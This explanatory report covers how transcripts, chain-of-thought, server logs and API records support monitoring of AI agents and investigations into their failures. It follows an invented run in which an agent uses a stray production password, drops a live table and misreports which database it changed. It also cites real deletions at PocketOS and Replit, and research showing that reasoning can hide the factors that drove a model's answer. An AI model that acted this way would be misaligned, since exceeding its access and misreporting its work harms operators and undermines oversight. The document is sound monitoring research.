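# What chain-of-thought, system logs and API monitoring can and cannot show about AI agents

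## An agent's run and the three records it leaves

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, so it can act over many steps instead of only answering. Companies use agents to write software, compile research and make purchases. When an agent does something harmful or unexpected, investigators mostly have three kinds of record. The transcript contains the instructions, the reasoning text the model wrote before acting (its chain of thought), the actions it requested and the results. System logs are the records that operating systems, networks and databases keep of activity on them, whether or not an agent caused it. The third record comes from the model's provider, which can store and check the requests and responses that pass through its API, the interface that outside software uses to reach the model.

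Different people usually hold these records, and none of the records is complete. This matters more as agents take on longer tasks. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, 2026) says that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and that recent incidents, including one during AISI's own testing, show that they sometimes do not. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), an AISI report, separates three jobs: auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation, and investigating after something has gone wrong. The three records serve monitoring and investigation.

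### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, builds the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on permissions and the current folder, and finally the user's request. It sends this prompt to the API. The model's response ends in either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the scaffold to run something, such as a command or a search. If it is a tool call, the scaffold runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message with no tool call, which can take one pass or hundreds.

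Codex resends the accumulated history with every request, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. An investigator can therefore read nearly all of a short run in its last request.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the history of a long run approaches that limit, the scaffold compacts it, replacing older material with something shorter. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in its developer documentation that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in this process. An instruction such as "never touch production" could therefore be missing from the prompt when the agent needed it, even though an earlier request contains it word for word. To understand a given action, an investigator needs the prompt as it stood at that step.

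### An invented run

Suppose a small company sells concert tickets. It has a test database, which its engineers are allowed to break, and a production database, which holds the real sales. An engineer runs a coding agent on a laptop and has set it to execute shell commands without asking for approval. The company's operations team manages both database servers, and an outside provider serves the model.

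| Record | What writes it | Where it sits | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The scaffold | A file on the laptop | The engineer, and anyone else with access to the laptop's files |
| System log | The database server | The company's servers | The operations team |
| API record | The provider's service | The provider's servers | Authorised staff at the provider |

The engineer types, "Tidy the test database and drop any tables we no longer use." The scaffold adds its standing instructions, opens a transcript on the laptop's disk and sends the first request. The provider's record begins with the same text. The database logs are empty because nothing has accessed the databases yet.

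The model writes a short chain of thought, concluding that it should list the tables before removing any, and then requests a tool call, a command that connects to the test server and lists them. The provider's service generates both texts, so it has both in full. The transcript on the laptop contains the whole tool call but often much less of the reasoning. In the sample that Bolin prints, the reasoning item is a brief summary and a block of encrypted text. Anthropic tells its API customers that what they see is "never the raw chain of thought". Depending on a setting, they get a summary or no text. They also get an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which their software passes back unread with the next request. The engineer therefore has a copy of the full reasoning that only the provider can decrypt.

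The scaffold runs the command, and the test server rejects the password, which a colleague changed last week. The server logs the time, the account name, the laptop's network address and the failure. The scaffold copies the error message into the transcript, under the same identifier as the call that caused it, and sends it to the model with the next request. The provider doesn't have the error message until then. If the laptop had lost its connection just after the command ran, the API record would contain the request to run the command but not the result.

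Now the model writes: "The test password fails. There is another connection string in the deploy folder, probably for the same server." The string is actually for the production server. The agent prints the file with one tool call and uses the string to log in with the next. The production server accepts the login and returns a list of tables, including `sales_archive`, which has had no new rows for a year. The production log shows an ordinary successful login by an account called "deploy". The transcript now contains the production password. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that if a command prints a credential, the value is saved in the transcript file, which is unencrypted and protected only by the operating system's file permissions. Anyone who gives such a transcript to an investigator may also be giving them working passwords.

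In its next chain of thought, the model takes a year without new rows as proof that nobody uses the table, although the finance team reads it every quarter. The model requests the command that deletes `sales_archive`, and the scaffold runs it. The production log records the time, the "deploy" account, the laptop's address and the text of the command. The server returns only a confirmation, which the scaffold adds to the transcript and forwards to the provider. The model then reports in its closing message that it has removed one unused table from the test database. The loop ends because that response contains no tool call.

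The closing message is wrong about which database lost a table, and it is probably the only part of the transcript the engineer reads that day.

### Two real deletions

A similar case occurred on 24 April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that the agent met a credential mismatch in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system, and then used an access token with very broad permissions. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) says the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours.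 Nine seconds is too short for a person to read a log and intervene, so the records were useful mostly for investigating the deletion afterwards.

Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case from July of that year. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the software company Replit when it deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent changes to production systems.

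In both cases the agent afterwards produced something like a confession. Such a text should carry very little weight as an explanation, because the model writes it after the event, in answer to a question, from whatever part of the run is still in its prompt. An investigator can check it against the records like any other output.

### Who holds the records in practice

The three records do not always have separate holders. When someone uses Claude Code through the web, the agent runs on virtual machines that Anthropic manages, and its outbound traffic passes through a proxy that keeps an audit log. Anthropic then serves the model, operates the machine and logs the traffic, though a customer's own database would still keep its log elsewhere. Codex can send its requests to any service that implements the same interface, as Bolin notes. An organisation that serves its own model can therefore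 hold both the transcript and the API record, leaving no outside copy to compare them with.

The deployer, meaning whoever puts the agent into use, keeps logs, and so do tool providers, the outside services that the agent calls. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper on how to make agents' activity traceable, suggests that a deployer's logs are better for understanding how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, and a tool provider's logs for understanding what the tool itself did to the world. In the PocketOS case, the cloud provider was a tool provider.

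These records may be deleted before anyone looks for them. Claude Code keeps its local transcripts for 30 days by default, and Anthropic's standard retention period for commercial customers is also 30 days. Some customers can arrange for the provider to retain nothing. If the invented company's finance team opens its quarterly report six weeks after the deletion, the transcript and the API record may both be gone, leaving only the server log, if the operations team keeps it that long.

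### What an investigator wants to know

A monitor is a person, a program or a second model that reads an agent's record to flag misbehaviour. AISI's *Technical primer*, published in December 2026, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. According to the primer, effective monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and the pursuit of a strategy that nobody approved. Some monitors read only the tool calls and outputs, which is called action-only monitoring. Others read the chain of thought, either alone or together with the tool calls and outputs.

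During a run, a monitor mainly has to decide whether to raise an alarm. Afterwards, an investigator has four questions to answer, and it helps to separate them because the records are more useful for some than for others.

The system log is the best record of what happened, because the server writes it without any involvement of the model. In the invented run, it shows which database lost a table, and the agent's closing message is wrong about this. The log is less useful for showing how the error arose. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, lists several ways a tool step can fail: the tool malfunctions, or the agent selects the wrong tool, supplies the wrong arguments, or uses tools in the wrong order. In the example, the database client worked correctly but received the wrong address. To see that, an investigator has to compare the tool call in the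 transcript with the entry in the server log.

**Why did the agent do it?** The main evidence is the chain of thought, which is available as a summary in the transcript or in full from the provider. The line in the server log is consistent with all three of AISI's categories. In the reasoning, the phrase "probably for the same server" points to a mistake. If the model had written that this was the production server but that the instruction to tidy up surely covered it, the deletion would look like an unauthorised action. A written plan to delete the table so that a failing check would pass would suggest an unsanctioned strategy. The classification can therefore depend on a few words that a summary might drop. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers retain the full text for investigators, but cautions that written reasoning is not always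 faithful to the process that produced the action.

**Would it do so again?** The record of a single run can't show this, since the same agent can act differently the next time it is given the same task. But the transcript and the API record can supply the details needed to test it by experiment. Ezell and colleagues ask for the complete inputs to the model, the exact version of the model and the surrounding system, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is.

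**Who is answerable?** Answering this takes all three records and some facts that are in none of them. The server log records the deletion under "deploy", an account that several people and programs may share. The transcript connects that use of the account to one engineer's session and one instruction. The API record shows which customer's credentials were used to make and pay for the requests. It can also be used to check the transcript, which is a plain text file on the laptop of someone with an interest in the outcome.

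Responsibility may also depend on choices people made before the run. Under Anthropic's documentation, the operator decides which tool calls run without approval, and the engineer had approved shell commands in advance. A colleague had left a production password in a readable file. The makers of the scaffold and of the model may have some responsibility as well. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that an agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a user it has every reason to trust, in which case the agent has not malfunctioned. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), written after a summer in which agents from several leading developers got into outside computer systems, the lawyers Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability. The ticket company's case is a mild example. Without the reasoning text, the company could show that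 its engineer's agent deleted the table, but it would struggle to show whether the fault lay in a vague instruction, a stray password or the model.

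## Why an agent's run does not repeat

If the ticket company restored `sales_archive` from a backup, put every password back as it was, and gave the same agent the same instruction, the agent might delete the table again. It might instead stop at the rejected password and ask the engineer for the new one, in which case the company would learn very little from the rerun about the original deletion. Engineers call this variation between runs non-determinism. Some of it comes from deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words, some from rounding in the computers that run the model, and the rest from whatever has changed around the agent since the last run.

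### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula, known as softmax:

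$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature. Lowering the temperature widens the gap in probability between likely and unlikely tokens, and raising it narrows the gap.

In a simplified example, only three tokens can come next after the test server rejects the agent's password: "ask" (the engineer), "look" (for another password) and "stop", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The agent therefore looks for another password in about one run in four. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the logits to 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of "look" falls to 11.7%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "ask" approaches 100%. When the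 temperature is set to exactly zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

An investigator can't rely on setting a model's temperature to 0 to repeat a run. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, according to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many providers' models. For models that do accept the setting, Anthropic warns that even at 0.0 "the results will not be fully deterministic".

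Another option is to keep the randomness but start the random number generator from the same number, called a seed, for every run. OpenAI has offered a seed setting, and tells developers that outputs will "mostly" be identical if the seed, the other settings and an identifier for its server configuration all match. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, cautions that responses can still vary even when all of these match.

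### Rounding and server load

Temperature zero removes the random draw, but the text can still vary because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Computers store most numbers in a model in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits, and round off the rest. For example, a machine that keeps three digits might add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and it loses the second 4 in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

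Real chips keep more digits, so the discrepancies are tiny and the highest-scoring token usually stays the highest. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that when the top two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny discrepancy can swap them. The model then continues from a different token, and everything it writes afterwards can differ.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on one graphics chip (GPU) gives results identical to the last bit. The order of addition can still change between two identical requests, but the post shows that this is mostly not because the GPU's parallel parts finish in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought.

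The post attributes the variation to batching. A server processes many customers' requests together to save time, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, each core of the chip can take one request's sum and add it up from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a single sum across several cores and combines the partial results at the end. Grouping the same numbers differently changes the rounding, so an agent's next word can depend on how busy the server is.

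Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 completions gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the type or number of GPUs also changes the output at temperature zero, and that storing numbers with more digits nearly removes this effect.

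### What deterministic inference costs, and who can switch it on

A server can avoid the problem by adding numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that took 26 seconds on the ordinary server took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

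On a shared server, deterministic output for one customer may also slow other customers' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test with eleven simultaneous requests, only one of which needed deterministic output. The whole batch had to use the slower method, and its throughput fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this is why operators mostly keep deterministic inference for debugging. Faster methods are appearing, such as *CoRun* (2026), which controls the shape of each batch instead of replacing the arithmetic routines and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than the batch-invariant approach.

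A server's deterministic mode can also fail to give identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source server programs. The tests varied the batch, how the server split long prompts, and how it reused earlier computation, then checked whether the logits matched bit for bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic set-ups matched in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches in every type of test. The researchers' own server matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it runs on a single GPU, and its guarantee doesn't extend to other hardware or compiler versions.

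Whoever operates the server decides whether to use such a mode. An organisation that serves an open-weight model itself can switch it on, preferably before an incident. The ticket company can't, because it rents its model through an API. It would have to rely on the provider, which would have to find hardware and software that match those of the original run.

### Changes around the agent

Even repeatable arithmetic gives the same output only for the same input, and an agent gets most of its input from its surroundings. A web page may have changed since the first run, or a search engine may rank its results differently. Some agents keep notes between sessions, so the second run may start with information from the first. In the ticket company's case, the first run itself changed the surroundings by removing `sales_archive`, which a second run would not find unless someone had restored it.

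Timing can have the same effect. A slow server may answer in one run and time out in another. According to OpenAI's developer changelog for autumn 2026, its agent service now compacts long histories in the background by default and has an experimental option to remind the model periodically of the current time. Background compaction may finish at a different step in each run, and a reminder that reads 14:03 instead of 14:02 changes the prompt. Agents that share files or a database add more variation, because each may find another's half-finished work.

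The model itself may also have changed. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, every hour for more than four months. They used shifts in token probabilities to identify 37 suspected changes that the providers had not disclosed, 34 of them to open-weight models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. In a later study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One provider, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter model from the French developer Mistral to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Neither study's method can distinguish a new model from a change in the servers, but either kind of change could spoil an attempt to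 repeat a run.

### How much agents vary in practice

The largest recent measurement uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems with automated tests. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran every problem ten times under each of twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical attempts, and setting the temperature to zero didn't eliminate the difference.

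Those totals understate the variation on any single problem, because chance failures on some problems cancel out chance successes on others. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. So on about 37% of the problems, five identical attempts would include both successes and failures.

Bjarnason and colleagues also show that the first difference between two runs can be small. In two runs at temperature zero, an agent trying to fix a bug in the web framework Django wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning. It then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

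The agents in that study used live tools, so some of the variation may have come from changes in what the tools returned. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, removed this possibility by simulating ten tools that always return the same result for the same request. Six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each at temperature 1. On a scale where 1 means identical, the runs scored 0.87 for the order of tool calls and 0.69 for the arguments supplied to the tools. On vague tasks, the score for arguments fell to 0.52. Fewer than 5% of the closing messages matched word for word.

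Yagubyan found that differing arguments did not predict failure, and explains that many differences were trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. This gives little reassurance about agents that work through a command line. For example, the ticket company's agent calls the same tool whether it connects to the test server or the production server, and only the argument differs. Its instruction to drop tables "we no longer use" was also vague.

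An agent can be consistently wrong. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had four models answer 200 research questions ten times each at temperature 0.7, and counted 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per question, depending on the model. When a model used at most two sequences on a question, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when it used four or more. But on 5.5% to 10% of the questions, a model used only one or two sequences and its most common answer was wrong. An agent that deletes the table in every rerun may have the same misunderstanding each time.

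In a smaller test at temperature zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same actions every time, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different action sequences per question and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3. Mehta's main runs averaged only four or five steps, though, and newer models have replaced most of the models tested in all three studies, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

### How small differences compound

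Long runs are much harder to repeat than short ones. If each step repeats with probability $p$, independently of the others, a run of $n$ steps repeats in full with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$, a run of 10 steps repeats about 90% of the time, a run of 100 steps about 37%, and a run of 500 steps less than 1%. For a 100-step run to repeat 95% of the time, each step would have to repeat with probability 0.9995.

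The assumption of equal, independent steps is a simplification. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs usually began to differ within the first 1% of their tokens. After that, the two copies of the model are responding to different histories, so there is no reason to expect their next steps to match.

Different runs can still have the same outcome. An agent can list a database's tables with different commands in each run and then delete the same table. The 0.37 is the chance of repeating the whole path, and the chance of another deletion could be higher or lower. Estimating that chance requires running the agent repeatedly and counting how often it deletes the table.

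### How many reruns are enough

Suppose the agent deletes the production table in 1% of runs under the original conditions. The chance that none of $n$ reruns includes the deletion is $0.99^n$, so the company would need 299 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It would need 29 reruns for a behaviour that occurs in 10% of runs, and 2,995 for one that occurs in 0.1%.

If the company reruns the agent $n$ times and the deletion never recurs, it can be 95% confident that the deletion rate is below about $3/n$. This bound is the rate $p$ at which $n$ reruns would have a 5% chance of producing no deletions. It comes from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, where the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three hundred reruns without a deletion put the rate below about 1%, while twenty are still compatible with a rate of 14%.

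Rare behaviour matters when an agent is run often. If customers run an agent 10,000 times a day, something it does once in 1,000 runs will happen about ten times a day. An investigator who reruns the agent 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

This arithmetic requires the reruns to be independent. Mehta points out that they would not be if earlier runs had modified a database, so the company has to restore its databases before every attempt. It should also leave the original run out of the count. People investigated that run because it went wrong, so including it would make the behaviour look more common than it is.

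### Replay and resampling

Investigators can re-examine a run in two ways, both sometimes called "replay". In a strict replay, software steps through the recorded run and supplies each model output and tool result at the point where it originally arrived, without querying the model again. In resampling, the investigator restores the situation at some recorded point and has the model continue from there many times.

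Replay works even though models are non-deterministic, because it uses the model's stored responses instead of calling the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that computes a short fingerprint of each request to the model and, during replay, looks up the stored response with the same fingerprint. According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), replay requires the same task, code and settings, and a recording of every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. The software in between must behave deterministically, and the replay program must check each request against the recorded one before it returns the stored result.

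For the ticket company, a replay could rebuild the prompt at each step and check whether the scaffold sent the database exactly the command the model had requested. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), which studied failed runs in a test environment of simulated apps, distinguishes between matching the printed output, the changes to the database, the verdict of an automatic checker and the state that a later program would need. A replay can match the original run on one of these and leave another unspecified.

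Resampling can show how likely the deletion was from a given point in the run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the procedure. The steps before the chosen one stay as recorded, the model decides that step again, and the agent runs on to the end. Repeating this many times gives the share of bad outcomes, with a margin of error. Suppose that 20 of 100 continuations end in a deletion when the model starts just after the rejected password, and 90 of 100 when it starts just after the sentence "probably for the same server". The deletion would then have been easy to avoid after the rejected password but hard to avoid once the model had written that sentence. Investigators can also test a suspected cause by changing one detail of the prompt and comparing the shares.

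Generating new continuations is much harder to set up than replay. The continuations may request things the original run never did, and *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that the recorded tool responses then contain no answer. The company would need working copies of both databases, reset after every attempt, and the same version of the model. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, does not promise to reproduce the outputs of hosted models, because the models change over time, and it considers re-running a prompt a month later a new experiment.

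### Does a complete recording solve the problem?

A full set of prompts, outputs, tool results and server logs would show what the agent did, step by step, however random its choices were. Accident investigators can likewise establish what happened in a plane crash without repeating it. Non-determinism is therefore no excuse for being unable to say which table the agent deleted or which password it used.

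A recording preserves what happened in one run, but people usually also want to know what the agent tends to do. If one agent deletes the production table in half of all runs and another does so once in 10,000, the recordings of their deletions could be identical. Yet the first agent is unfit for the job, while the second may be acceptable with a backup and a password that grants less access. Deterministic inference returns the same run when given the same seed and inputs, so an investigator has to vary the seed to estimate how often the agent deletes the table.

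The difference matters most when the company tries to prevent another deletion. Suppose the deletion happens in 1% of runs, and the engineer adds an instruction telling the agent never to use credentials it finds in other folders. Twenty test runs then pass without a deletion. If the new instruction had no effect, there would still be an 82% chance of this result.

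## What the chain of thought reveals and how that is measured

One sentence in the ticket company's transcript suggests that the deletion was a mistake: "There is another connection string in the deploy folder, probably for the same server." This sentence is useful evidence only if the text a model writes before acting has some connection to why it acts. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost anything, so investigators need grounds for assuming that the connection exists.

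### Reasoning text as working memory

The main reason to expect a chain of thought to reveal a model's reasoning is how these models compute. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by some 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and other organisations, argues that a model needs its written reasoning to complete hard enough tasks.

Nearly all leading models are transformers. A transformer produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. Later tokens can draw on what the layers computed for earlier ones, but a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through a token the model writes, which enters the first layer as new input.

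Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can carry out one step of a calculation. If a task takes 500 steps, each needing the result of the one before, the model can't complete it in one pass through its layers. It has to use the chain of thought as memory, writing down intermediate results and reading them again, as a person does with long division. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) supports this mathematically. A chain of thought that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input lets a transformer solve more problems with inherently sequential steps.

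This shows that the text contains information the model uses, but people also have to be able to read it. Korbak and colleagues think people usually can, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words in their reasoning much as people do. Training also helps, because developers of reasoning models mostly reward only the final answer, which puts less pressure on the reasoning to look good.

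Models also write out their reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues call this propensity, as opposed to necessity, and say nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far depends on each. In the ticket company's case, trying a second password and dropping a table took very little reasoning, so the agent probably could have done both without writing anything. If so, the investigators have their sentence only because the agent tends to write out its reasoning, and a different model, or the same model after more training, might not.

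The paper lists other reservations. A model could do its harmless reasoning in the text and the incriminating part in its internal activations, even on a hard task. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust agents with important systems. Future models may do more of their reasoning in their internal activations, or learn to disguise what they write. Researchers are also experimenting with architectures that reason in numbers instead of words, and the argument's premise would not hold for such architectures.

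### Testing the necessity argument

Earlier studies had found models following a hint or a bias without mentioning it, but mostly on questions easy enough to answer without reasoning. Defenders of monitoring could reply that the model had already chosen its answer and the written reasoning was a rationalisation. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, looked for failures that this reply can't explain. They distinguish four levels of necessity for the chain of thought, illustrated here with the ticket company and the suspicion that the engineer's word "tidy" made a deletion more likely.

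| Level | What needs the chain of thought | How "tidy" might matter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The agent could choose the same command at once |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The agent must reason about which tables are in use, but "tidy" could tip the final choice separately |
| 2 | Processing the factor under suspicion | "Tidy" slightly biases many steps of the reasoning, none of which is about the word |
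| 3 | A run of consecutive steps devoted mainly to that factor | The agent has to work out at length what the engineer meant by "tidy" |

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, read a patient's record with 22 details and chose a diagnosis from ten thyroid conditions. The researchers kept only cases in which the model was right less than 1% of the time when it had to answer immediately. They then deleted one detail from the record and compared how often the model was right with and without that detail, sampling up to 2,000 chains of thought for each version.

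The comparison gives a minimum for how often the detail mattered. If the model is right in 50% of runs with the detail and 40% without it, at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%, depended on it. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and an entry headed "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. A second model checked whether the chains of thought used these details in the reasoning, rather than just copying them from the record, and found that they almost never did.

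Bürger and colleagues then tested whether the two details could have influenced the answer at the last moment, separately from the reasoning. They took reasoning generated without the detail, kept it unchanged up to the point where the model had settled on an answer, added the detail to the record and made the model answer immediately. This reproduced only about 7% of the effect of the patient's sex and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore came through the reasoning, although there was no sign of it in the text.

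One possible innocent explanation is that normal ranges for blood tests can differ between men and women, and a model may apply the right range without mentioning the patient's sex, as a doctor might. Bürger and colleagues also suggest that a detail may slightly bias many steps, or that the model reasons about it internally. They don't know which explanation is right. Their tasks were benign and their largest model had 31 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that a leading model could plan sabotage without writing about it.

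They expect monitoring to work at level 3, where the behaviour requires a long stretch of reasoning. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues ran experiments that probably reached that level and found almost perfect monitorability. The necessity argument still holds in this narrower form, so an investigator has good reason to expect traces of an elaborate plan but much less reason to expect traces of a nudge.

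Some evidence suggests that harder tasks do not produce more revealing text. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models on mathematics, code, science and instruction-following, and found that monitorability was consistently lower on harder test questions. However, many of their tests measure whether the reasoning reveals the influence of a hint, and following a hint takes little reasoning even when the question is hard.

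### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how accurately a chain of thought describes what produced the model's answer or action. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given behaviour from the record it is given. A chain of thought can have either property without the other, although people often treat faithfulness as a measure of monitorability.

The sentence about the deploy folder may faithfully explain why the agent used the second password. A monitor watching for access to production could still miss the problem, because the sentence doesn't show that the password belongs to the production server. The same monitor could catch it if it had a list of the company's servers and passwords. If the agent really chose `sales_archive` because of the word "archive" in its name, but wrote that a year without new rows proved nobody used it, the stated reason would be false.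 The text would still contain a plan to delete a table, which is enough for a monitor looking for deletions to flag.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example. A model doing long multiplication may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its text is then not completely faithful, but any monitor that knows the fact can follow the calculation. Guan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, say this is why the company measures monitorability and cares about faithfulness only where it affects monitoring. Complete faithfulness is also very hard to measure, because doing so requires knowing what the model actually computed.

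Faithfulness matters more for an investigation than for live monitoring. Live monitoring succeeds if it catches the deletion, whatever reason the agent gave, but an investigator needs to know why the agent did it.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested both directions on open-weight models. In one study, models judged whether pieces of code had security flaws. Interfering with a pattern of internal activity linked to spotting a flaw changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for randomly chosen patterns. This is modest evidence that the written step had some connection with the computation. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses using the code, the reasoning and the correct answer. The jury's grades for the main model were exactly right 42% of the time, whereas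 always giving the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, the jury accepted a fluent account of a memory overflow that could not happen.

In the other study, a model changed its answer after being told, falsely, that an expert endorsed a wrong option, and seven attempts to locate the cause inside the model failed. A monitor that read the chain of thought correctly sorted all 22 test cases into changed and unchanged. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the test detected no benefit from the reasoning text. A monitor's success is evidence about the chain of thought only if a monitor without access to it does worse.

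### OpenAI's evaluations

The broadest such comparison is OpenAI's study *Monitoring Monitorability*, described in the company's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The study has 13 evaluations in 24 environments (separate sets of tasks), some of which let the model use tools. The evaluations fall into three types.

In **intervention** tests, researchers change something in the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that this changed the model's behaviour. **Process** tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires one of a few theorems. Experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used. In **outcome-property** tests, researchers check whether a monitor can use the reasoning or the actions to predict something they can verify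 independently, such as whether a coding agent cheated to pass its tests.

For the ticket company, the question in an outcome-property test would be whether the agent deleted a production table, which the server log already shows. An investigator who wants to know why the agent deleted it is asking a question much closer to those in the intervention tests.

Monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than action-only monitors in almost every setting. OpenAI found most of the leading reasoning models of the time "fairly monitorable", with exceptions such as very low monitorability on Scruples, which tests whether the reasoning reveals that a model is changing its view to please the user. Giving the monitor more time to reason also helped, especially when it could read the chain of thought.

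Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI found, across a series of models it trained at different sizes, that a small model reasoning at length could nearly match a larger one reasoning briefly, while being much easier to monitor. This takes extra computing, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Two large reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards, did little harm to monitorability, but OpenAI cautioned that larger runs might harm it. Its system card for the later model Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower monitorability than in earlier models.

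However, the length of a chain of thought does not determine how well it can be monitored. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained 15 variants of three small models to reason more briefly. Monitors could still detect when a model was giving in to the user's opinions, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter. Misleading cues in medical questions became much harder to detect only when the reasoning was shortened the most, and the loss depended on how far training had shortened a model's reasoning from its usual length. One model wrote longer chains of thought than another and was still much less monitorable.

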